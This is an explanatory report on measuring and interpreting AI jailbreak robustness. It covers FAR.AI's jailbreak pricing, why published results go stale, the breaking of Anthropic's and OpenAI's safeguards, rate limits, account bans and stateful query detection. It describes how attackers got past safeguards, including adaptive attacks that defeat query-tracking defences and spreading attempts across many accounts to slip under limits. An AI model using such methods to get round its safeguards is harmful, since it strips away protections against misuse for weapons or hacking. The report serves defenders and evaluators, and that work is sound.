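The price depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For cyber requests to Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 per jailbreak found, while the table gives $206. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay $954. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the method that gives $24, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains by the one that gives $206. The order of the models is more stable. Under every assumption that Timm and colleagues tried, Grok was the cheapest and Gemini was between Grok and the other two.

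The technical report supports a weaker claim than the launch post, which also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The report counted a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one domain, and none of the 1,500 combinations was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Pricing a jailbreak that nobody found

For Fable 5 and Sol there is no number of jailbreaks to divide by. FAR.AI instead estimates a minimum price using a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose a share p of all the combinations work. The chance that n random ones all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

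p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 work. An attacker choosing at random would then need at least 333 tries on average. At $5 a trial, the minimum price is about $1,670, which is a third of the $5,000 the tester spent. A tester who spent twice as much and still found nothing would report twice the minimum for the same model.

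FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 comes from a longer formula that includes the same rule. Timm and colleagues give this figure wherever they found no combination that worked, including biology for Grok, so it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol. They describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but the rule sets a minimum only for average spending. If 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries.

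The rule also covers only attacks drawn from the same pool. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's replies, because such searches cost too much to run across hundreds of requests. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the strongest models. One of them is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that UK AISI announced in February 2026 and says can produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute's six-hour success against OpenAI's newest chatbot was also public by late May. Weeks later, FAR.AI's fixed attacks failed against both OpenAI models it tested. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

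### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI's prices include only what the model's provider charges for each query, not labour or the cost of replacing banned accounts. The launch post says that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. They are calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. For an attacker without it, Timm and colleagues consider the prices meaningful only for comparing models.

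Grading errors probably make the weaker models look slightly better than they are. In a check against 600 human-labelled answers, the automated graders missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. They graded answers on specificity and relevance but not correctness, so a jailbreak that produced confident but incorrect answers could have counted as a success. Timm and colleagues think this matters little, citing research that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. The UK institute's results support this view, since its universal jailbreaks obtained information nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards.

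FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them. The July results do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and Gray Swan's scores for those models are in a different unit, so we can't use them to extend the price list.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI has also turned its test into a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires a model's safeguards to stop every known or easily discovered variant of these jailbreaks from reliably obtaining practical help in the five domains. Competitors already run defences that stop these attacks, so failing is strong evidence against a developer. Because the standard covers only fixed attacks built largely from public material, passing is much weaker evidence in a developer's favour.

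Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence for developers who fall short, including filters that can read encoded text and take account of the whole conversation, and monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal activity before an answer appears. They also recommend testing combinations of attacks, because a model that resists two techniques separately may fail when an attacker uses them together. These defences take time to build, and the strongest ones they tested followed more than a year of work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

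### Checklist for reading a robustness figure

- **What counted as a success?** One harmful answer, half of a set of requests and three quarters of a domain are very different achievements.
- **Which domain did the testers attack?** Don't apply a result for biology to hacking, even for the same model.
- **Could the attackers adapt?** If they used a fixed list, treat the cost as an upper limit for a skilled attacker.
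- **When did the testers stop?** "None found" means none within their budget, so look for the number of attempts or the money spent.
- **What does the cost include?** Check for labour, software, computing and replacement accounts.
- **Were account bans and rate limits active?** If not, the figure covers only the model and its classifiers.
- **Did anyone check the answers?** A detailed answer can be wrong.
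- **How uncertain is the figure?** A single timed search supports only rough comparisons.
- **Which version did they test, and when?** Both the model and the attacks may have changed since.
- **How does the cost compare with the attacker's means?** A $300 jailbreak may deter a bored teenager but not a criminal gang, and only the threat model can show which of them matters.

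## How long a published robustness result stays true

FAR.AI published its prices for four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 29 July 2026. In August OpenAI released another version of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month. The August version replaced an older ChatGPT model, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July version. FAR.AI cannot have tested the August version, so its price for "GPT-5.6 Sol" applies to only some of OpenAI's products.

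A change in the product is only one reason a published result may no longer hold. The reasons all look the same from outside, because in each case a model that scored well turns out to be easy to break, but different reasons call for different responses.

### Why results stop holding

Some results were never true against an attacker who adapts. This happens when a developer tests a defence only on a fixed list of old prompts, and the first person to design an attack around it gets through. Circuit breakers, a defence that Gray Swan released in 2024, is a likely example. It trains a model to erase its internal representations of harmful content. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) credits it with a substantial improvement in robustness but adds that people publicly broke it within hours of release. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (mikes, 2024), a LessWrong post from 15 July, a few days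 after Gray Swan published its code, reports a moderate weakness to attack and a rise in refusals of harmless prompts from 4% to 38.5% on one test set. Attack research can't have moved far in a few days, so the original tests had probably missed something. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested twelve published defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each. The attacks got past most of them over 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

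Other results were accurate until attackers learned something new. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that paid testers had found no universal jailbreak against its newest classifiers. On 17 February UK AISI announced an automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The January result still accurately describes what those testers could do, but it may overstate how hard a jailbreak would be to find for someone who has the new method. CNAS says the method started a new era of easier jailbreak discovery, and cites the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. That is weak evidence about the January result, because GPT-5.5 is another company's model and the jailbreak was for hacking, whereas Anthropic's testers were asking about weapons. Detectors can also become less accurate without any single breakthrough. Over nine months, the share of attacks that one fixed detector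 missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% (see the section on monitoring).

A technique can also exist for some time before most attackers hear of it. Once someone publishes it, novices can copy it, and an estimate of the expert hours an attack takes no longer applies to them. FAR.AI built some of its successful attacks from parts a person could find in about fifteen minutes of searching, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Old techniques can work on new models too. The security company 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5, which was suspended three days after release, and reports that eleven worked on the first day with no new research. That count doesn't show how dangerous the answers were.

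Finally, the developer may change the product, which can make it stronger or weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for the July release, gives results for the model's own refusals, without classifiers. On the most severe biology requests, Sol gave a safe response 94.3% of the time, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. Sol was also much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions. A model's own refusals can therefore become less strict from one release to the next, although Sol also had new classifiers around it.

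### When the score rises instead

A score on fixed prompts can also improve over time without the model becoming much harder to attack. Developers see which prompts succeed and train against those prompts or similar ones.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards active, the best one it found completed 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the same jailbreak completed none. A test using only that jailbreak would now give the model a perfect score, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing.

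The same report tracks known prompt injections, instructions an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of the attacks in one set, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% and GPT-5.5 resisted 100%. Some of this improvement is surely real, since scores on a harder set also rose, from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for Sol. But a test that every new model passes can't detect further progress or a small decline. On a separate jailbreak test, where the attacker adapts during the conversation, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI has also added harder tests of forbidden content, built from real conversations, because its standard ones had become too easy.

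### What happened to nine dated results

Developers often report how long they tested a model, which readers can mistake for a claim that it is secure. OpenAI told SC Media that testers had spent about 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5, and at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it within a day of its release in August 2025. The table lists this case alongside expert tests of newly built safeguards and results that did claim robustness. The times for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from CNAS.

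| Date | Result or system | Test conditions | Time to first reported break | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Circuit breakers, said to improve robustness substantially | Code and models open to anyone | Hours, according to Peng and colleagues; days for the first dated check above | Not named; then mikes |
| Reported 3 February 2025 | Prototype of Constitutional Classifiers: no universal jailbreak | 183 people, over 3,000 hours in two months | None during the test | Nobody |
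| 3–10 February 2025 | Updated Constitutional Classifiers, public challenge | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, no repairs | Held for five days; universal jailbreak by the end of the seventh | Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, after about 5,000 hours of testing | Public release | Within a day, not shown to be universal | At least three groups, including NeuralTrust |
| January 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers++: no universal jailbreak | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | 30 hours, for a serious weakness that was not universal | A paid tester |
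| April 2026 | GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests | Expert testing | 6 hours, universal | UK AISI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Expert testing, reported at launch | Hours for a single exchange, days for long tasks | UK AISI |
| Before 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking requests | Expert testing with extra access; repairs between rounds | Often within hours, universal | UK AISI |
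| 29 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5: no universal jailbreak | FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations | None during the test | Nobody |

The times range from hours to "none", but the attackers' skill, the help they got and the definition of a break also varied. The two best-documented histories show how much these differences matter.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples that another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The company first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with a single strategy, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical, so this result applied to a stricter system than customers would have accepted.

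Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day the company announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to succeed on all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Jan Leike of Anthropic announced the first success on 9 February, in a post quoted by the technology news site The Decoder (2025), and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By 13 February the company had reviewed the entries and judged one universal. It called another borderline because the participant had supplied parts of the final answer. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

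Anthropic says two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed any weakness it found. Five days is therefore how long one fixed version lasted against many participants who had a grader and, from the third day, the chance of a cash prize.

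The difference between the two results could be luck, so it doesn't establish that the improved version was weaker than the prototype. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The tests also used different questions and definitions of success.

Later tests of the same design were less favourable. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack an implementation protecting a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In 695,000 attempts, the testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer on more than five of eight questions. Four of these attacks worked on all eight questions. They took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the testers' estimates.

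These results led to the changes described in the first section. In 198,000 attempts against the final version, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, testers found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. The rate of high-risk weaknesses fell from about 19 per million attempts to 5, but the new rate is based on a single discovery. At the old rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final version is probably stronger, but these numbers alone are not enough to establish that.

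A better reason for caution is that the final version's clean result comes from the same kind of paid programme that missed the universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version. The result shows that the system resists capable people working for a bounty, but not whether it would resist a specialist team with its own software.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

FAR.AI reported no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, and five days later, on 3 August 2026, an article mentioned that someone had found one. The test dates do not support the conclusion that FAR.AI's result stayed true for less than a week, although the publication dates suggest it.

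*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks, but does not say who found it or when. The description fits the jailbreaks that UK AISI found before OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, published its results almost three weeks after that release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, a July newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, gives the same order of events.

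Both results can be true. UK AISI's testers adapted their attacks, and OpenAI gave them information that ordinary users don't have: the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that checks for harmful content, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks without this help. OpenAI had also repaired the system in the meantime, working before launch to reproduce and block each jailbreak that UK AISI had reported. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, and FAR.AI's result does not show whether it was right.

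The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI jailbroke the model in six hours, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI has since changed, and the table has no time for the updated version.

### Why there is no half-life

The available data don't support any estimate of a half-life for robustness results, meaning the time it takes for half of them to fail. Such a figure would let readers discount an old score according to its age.

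There are too few cases, to begin with. Take the public challenge, which has the best records. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate h per hour of effort. The chance that a system survives t hours is then

S(t) = e^(−ht),

and the half-life is ln 2 / h. One discovery in 3,700 hours gives a half-life of about 2,600 hours of effort. But a single discovery is compatible with a wide range of rates, and the 95% confidence interval for the half-life runs from about 460 hours to 100,000.

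Even a precise half-life in hours of effort would not translate into a date, because the pace of attacks varies. The challenge attracted 3,700 hours of work in a week, and at that pace a half-life of 2,600 hours would pass in five days. The prototype's testers worked about 3,000 hours in two months, so at their pace it would take about seven weeks, and a system that nobody attacks can keep its good score indefinitely.

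The assumption of a constant rate also looks wrong. All four entrants who passed every level did so on the last two days. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. People learned over the week, or worked harder once there was a prize. Either way, a system that has survived one week may be more likely to fail in the next.

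Effort is hard to compare between tests as well. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the 1,736 hours for their final system from computer logs, while the 27-hour average for the older system comes from the testers' own reports. An hour in either test is not equivalent to an hour of work by UK AISI, which has specialist staff and privileged access.

Many breaks also never become public. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a specific route for reporting jailbreaks, and their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025 and received only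 an automated reply. Unpublished breaks make robustness results look more durable than they are. News coverage has the opposite effect because it includes breaks on the day of release but not systems that survive a year, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Repairs during a test also make it harder to estimate how long a result holds. Each time UK AISI reported a jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed the system, so the next round tested a different one. An analysis would have to treat each round as a test of a separate system, with its own start date, effort and outcome, but OpenAI has published only a summary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model and the time taken to fix them. If these records also included the effort behind each discovery, they could eventually support an estimate for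 one type of attacker in one domain.

### Keeping a test fresh

Testers can keep some of their attacks private so that developers cannot train on them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that FAR.AI held some attacks back. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar within their own company, comparing classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from testers whose work had never been used in training. This is stricter than setting aside a random sample, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

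Outsiders can't check whether the attacks in a private test were any good, and the attacks don't stay private for long. To test a hosted model, the tester has to send the prompts to the developer, who may store and study them. A private set therefore works best the first time someone uses it on a given company's model.

Testers can also write new attacks for each round, but then a change in the score may come from the test instead of the model. In February 2026, MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, published a method meant to limit this problem. It assigns each attack to exactly one category, based on how the attack influences the model. Testers can then follow documented rules to write new examples for every category and keep the balance between categories the same across editions. MLCommons plans to revise the categories as new attacks appear. The method covers only single-message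 attacks, and it is a plan for building benchmarks that has not yet produced any scores.

Testers should run the old and new attack sets on the same model version at least once. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on the old set and 6% on the new one, the four-point difference comes from the change in test set, and they should not report it as a decline in security.

Rolling retests repeat the measurement on a schedule. The security company F5 (2026) reissues a ranking of models every month. Its August edition added sixteen models and ranked Claude Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest, in agreement with FAR.AI. Adding new models keeps a ranking current, but it doesn't show whether the older results still hold. Checking that requires continuing to attack a model after its release, which OpenAI says it does with automated tests.

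A developer that keeps a copy of each released version can go further and find out why a result changed.

| Test to run | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|
| Old attacks on the old version | Chance, or a change in the grading |
| Old attacks on the current version | The product changed |
| New attacks on the old version | Attackers improved, or the first test was too weak |
| Fresh variants of the old attacks on the current version, compared with the originals | If the variants succeed more often, the developer has fitted the defence to the original prompts |

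To find out whether attackers have improved or the first test was weak, the developer can check whether the successful attack uses only ideas that were public at the time of that test. If it does, the original testers could have tried it. Outsiders can rarely run the full comparison, because companies seldom keep old hosted versions available after replacing them.

### A score with an expiry date

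A published result should include enough detail for a reader to judge whether it still applies. The template below uses invented figures for the publisher whose model must not reveal the murderer in its detective novels.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | No universal jailbreak; one narrow jailbreak, after 11 hours |
| What counts as success | The murderer's name, in at least 15 of 20 novels for a universal jailbreak |
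| Test dates | 2–13 November 2026 |
| System version | Reader-chat model 4.2, input classifier 7, output classifier 5; account bans switched off |
| Attack set | 300 known attacks, 100 private ones written in October, and free attempts by people who could adapt |
| Effort spent | Four experienced testers, 160 hours, 9,000 attempts, $2,000 in model fees |
| Access | Same as an ordinary reader; no view of classifier scores |
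| Repairs during the test | None |
| Expiry | 13 February 2027, or earlier if one of the events below occurs |
| Events that end it early | New model or classifier version; changed threshold; new product feature; newly published attack method; credible report of a break |

The version entry needs to cover the classifiers and their thresholds because a developer can change them without changing the model's name. The effort entry lets a reader compare the testers' effort with that of the attacker in the threat model. If that attacker is a gang with ten full-time members, 160 hours of testing is less than half a week of the gang's work.

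The expiry date is a deadline for retesting, not a prediction of when the system will fail. Without a half-life, the publisher has to choose the date by judgement. Three months is a reasonable upper limit for a leading model, given how quickly attacks and models changed in 2026. About a month separated Anthropic's January result from UK AISI's new attack method, and about a month separated OpenAI's July and August versions of the same model. A narrow tool that rarely changes and can do little harm could go longer. If the date passes without a new test, the publisher should keep the result on record but stop citing it as evidence that the system is secure today.

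Under these rules, FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol never applied to the August version. For the July version, which Codex users still had, the result would have remained valid until late October unless another event invalidated it sooner.

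## Setting rate limits and account penalties

Tests measure how many attempts or hours a jailbreak takes, but usually not how quickly a real service would allow those attempts. A developer can cap attempts and close the account of anyone who makes too many. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a nonprofit software-security group, recommends rate limits because so many attacks depend on experimenting with the model. Slowing the experiments makes them take more effort and gives the defender time to notice them.

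### How a limiter works

The usual method is the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket of permits. Engineers call the permits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the word fragments that a language model processes. A small service might run its bucket like this:

1. The bucket starts full, with 10 permits.
2. Each request uses up one permit, and the service answers it.
3. If the bucket is empty, the service rejects the request.
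4. A new permit arrives every six minutes, unless the bucket is already full.

A user can therefore send ten requests at once, but after that only ten an hour. In general, if the bucket holds B permits and refills at a rate r, an account can make at most

B + rT

requests in a period T. Here that is 10 + 10 × 24 = 250 in the first day. A counter that resets at midnight is simpler, but someone could use one day's whole allowance at 23:59 and the next day's two minutes later.

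Anthropic's developer page *Rate limits* describes a token bucket with separate limits on requests, the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. In late 2026 the lowest standard tier allowed 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, and the highest allowed 13,000. New customers may start below these levels. A "ramp limit" also restricts how fast a customer's use can grow beyond its recent peak.

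Limits of this size suit businesses but barely slow a search for a jailbreak. At 4,000 requests a minute, 700 attempts take less than 11 seconds. The lowest tier's cap on output would stretch that to about three and a half minutes if each answer were 500 tokens long. Anthropic also doesn't count text that its servers have stored from an earlier request, which helps anyone who resends a long prompt with small changes.

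### Counting flags instead of requests

A developer can tighten these caps, or count something else.

| What the limiter counts | Which attackers it slows | Which other users it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Those running fast automated searches | Busy customers |
| Word fragments | Those using long prompts or seeking long answers | Anyone working with long documents |
| Flagged requests | Those whose failed attempts the classifier notices | People whose work resembles misuse |
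| Near-repeats of one request | Those who adjust a prompt little by little | People who redraft, or run one task on many similar files |

Suppose a programmer sends 2,000 harmless requests a day through a coding tool, and an attacker makes 50 jailbreak attempts a day. A cap of 50 requests a day would block 1,950 of the programmer's requests and none of the attacker's. Suppose instead that the developer suspends any account with ten flagged requests in a day. If the classifier flags 90% of the attacker's attempts, the developer would suspend the attacker after about 11 attempts.

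The programmer's risk of being wrongly suspended depends on the classifier's false positive rate. At 0.05%, the rate of Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, the programmer gets one false flag a day on average and has about a one in nine million chance of reaching ten. At 0.38%, the average is 7.6 flags, and the chance of a suspension on any given day is about 24%.

These figures assume that false flags are spread evenly across users. A computer security teacher who sends 200 requests a day and has 5% of them flagged would reach the limit on a typical day. Such users need either a higher threshold or a way to prove what they do.

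### A limit that tightens as suspicion grows

An adaptive limit starts with mild restrictions and adds to them as flags accumulate. OpenAI describes one in its help pages. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky for cybersecurity or biology, the company may run extra checks on every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. The checks delay the answer and may block it. They stop after a period without risky activity, and new risky activity extends the period. The user may be able to retry with Luna, a less capable model that doesn't have these checks.

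If a company builds products on OpenAI's models and its traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the company a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the company's access to the model.

The publisher whose model must not name the murderer could use a simpler rule:

| Flagged messages in the past seven days | Response | How it ends |
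|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Normal service | – |
| 3–5 | The classifier reads each whole reply before the reader sees any of it | Automatically, as the flags become more than seven days old |
| 6–9 | The same, plus a warning and a limit of five messages an hour | Automatically, or earlier on appeal |
| 10 or more | Suspension | When a member of staff has read the messages, within two working days |

The early steps delay a wrongly suspected reader by a few seconds, so the publisher can apply them on weak evidence. A suspension does much more harm, so a person has to review it. To choose the thresholds, the publisher can replay a month of ordinary conversations and count how many honest readers would reach each step, then do the same with recorded attacks. A separate "ban evaluation" tests whether suspensions happen when the rule requires them. It is covered in the section on deciding whether the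 time bought is enough.

The suspension notice should state the rule, the date and how to appeal. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. If the reader wins, the publisher should delete the false flags from the count and add the messages to the classifier's harmless training examples, or the same reader will soon be suspended again.

Appeal routes vary, even within one company. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer suspended for suspicious cyber activity can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. But if OpenAI blocks an individual user of another company's product after what it considers a clear violation, it cannot currently lift the block.

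Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3%. We can't calculate an error rate from these numbers because few banned users appeal, and many of those who don't may be spammers who open another account instead. Anthropic also bans people for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. Still, tens of thousands of people regained access only because they appealed.

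### How much time a limit buys

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to one half gives the number of attempts needed for even odds:

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.693 / p.

An attacker whose attempts each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If each account is capped at 50 attempts a day, that takes 14 days with one account but less than 17 hours with 20 accounts, which allow 1,000 attempts a day. If each account has a token bucket that starts with 50 permits, the attacker can make all 1,000 attempts at once.

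If a ban after ten flagged attempts replaces the cap, and opening a replacement account takes two hours of work, the attacker has used up 69 accounts and is partway through the 70th by the 693rd attempt. Opening the 69 replacements takes 138 hours. Opening 20 accounts in advance saves some waiting, but the attacker still has to do that work. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

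| Chance per attempt | Share of attempts flagged | Attacker's goal | Attempts | Replacement accounts | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | All | Even odds | 693 | 69 | 138 |
| 0.1% | Half | Even odds | 693 | 34 | 68 |
| 0.1% | All | 95% chance | 2,995 | 299 | 598 |
| 1% | All | Even odds | 69 | 6 | 12 |

A classifier that misses half the attempts halves the attacker's work, and an attacker who is ten times better needs less than a tenth of the hours. The two hours needed to replace a banned account matter just as much. If a seller offered ready-made accounts at $5 each, 69 replacements would cost $345 and take almost no time. So a developer who wants bans to work has to find out how much time and money a new account takes.

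### When attempts are not equal

The formula treats all attempts alike, but as with Gray Swan's scores, the same average can come from prompts that all work occasionally or from a few that always work. If all the prompts work occasionally, a limit on near-repeats would help, because a model chooses its words partly at random and an attacker can otherwise keep sending one prompt until it succeeds. The limit would do nothing to stop an attacker from trying different prompts to find one that always works. If one prompt in 1,000 does, the attacker has a 50% chance of finding it by trying 500 different prompts.

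Real models are somewhere in between. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured what they call a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts had a chance that was below 1% but not zero, including jailbreaks that the model nearly always refused. For n different prompts, each sent once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

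1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This chance can become high even if no single prompt works often, because many small risks add up.

Larger collections of prompts are also likely to contain a more dangerous one. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is regular enough to forecast. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C n^(−k),

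where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test. For example, suppose that Q is 0.01% for 100 prompts and 0.1% for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. The formula predicts 0.56% for 10,000 prompts and 2.1% for 100,000. Someone who copied that last prompt would have even odds of success after about 34 tries, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have missed it.

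To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to predict how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

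Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but isn't the same as the chance of a useful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues, which found that when a jailbreak is tried repeatedly on each request in a benchmark, the share of requests on which it eventually succeeds also grows predictably with the number of attempts.

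Both the total number of harmful requests that reach the model and the number from each account matter when setting limits. A thousand people who make ten attempts each can find what one person would find in 10,000, possibly without any of them reaching a personal limit. Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecast continuously on a live service to estimate how much longer it can operate at low risk. However, their prompts did not adapt to the model's replies, so attackers who learn from refusals, as Gandalf's players did, should find a working prompt sooner than forecast.

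### What query tracking did for image classifiers

The idea of watching for near-repeats comes from research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a dog for a truck can send thousands of slightly different versions of one photo and see how the label changes. The pictures look suspicious only when they are viewed together.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence that stored each account's recent pictures, compared every new picture with the 50 most similar, and would cancel the account if the new one was too close to them on average. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. If each replacement account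 took two hours, 288 bans would mean 576 hours of work for one mislabelled picture. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) mentions that one defence forced people who copy a model by collecting its answers to open as many as 65 accounts.

Counting by account works only if attackers can't easily get new accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumed that they could open as many as they liked, so its system compared each picture with recent ones from all users. It rejected every near-repeat but didn't ban anyone. It detected most attacks within two to six pictures, and attackers who persisted never succeeded. Its store of past pictures had to be emptied every day or so, but an attacker who waited for each reset would still have needed about three years to complete the fastest attack.

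This success did not hold against attacks designed with the defence in mind. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four query-tracking defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 system. Their adaptive attacks raised the success rate from near zero to almost 100% on several sets of images. Each rejection or ban revealed something about which queries the defence counted as similar. To reveal less, Chen and colleagues had suggested banning an account only after a random number of further requests.

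The early results may not carry over to language models. Li and colleagues tested only images and left text for later work. Two prompts can mean the same thing without sharing a word, and honest users often send near-repeats. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives security camera stills as an example of harmless images that such a defence may flag. A company that sends the same letter template to a language model a thousand times a day would have the same problem. A developer can avoid many of these false alarms by comparing new requests only with ones that the classifier has already flagged.

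### Where limits fail

An attacker can get around per-account limits by spreading attempts across many accounts. OWASP therefore recommends adding a cap on total use across all accounts. But on a service with a million conversations a day, 693 attempts are too few to change the total noticeably. A cap on the total number of flagged requests would be more sensitive, but if it blocked users automatically, an attacker could deliberately trigger it and lock everyone out. It is safer to use this cap to alert staff. The developer could also link accounts that behave alike and count their flags together, as the section on monitoring discusses.

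When a reseller offers a model inside its own product, an attacker can be hard to single out because the developer may see thousands of people as one customer. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that resellers attach a stable, scrambled identifier for each user to every request, so that it can block one person instead of the whole company. A reseller that leaves the identifiers out risks losing access for all its users, which gives honest resellers a good reason to include them, but a dishonest one could give the same person a new identifier every day. OpenAI also tells resellers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but it depends on the resellers to do this.

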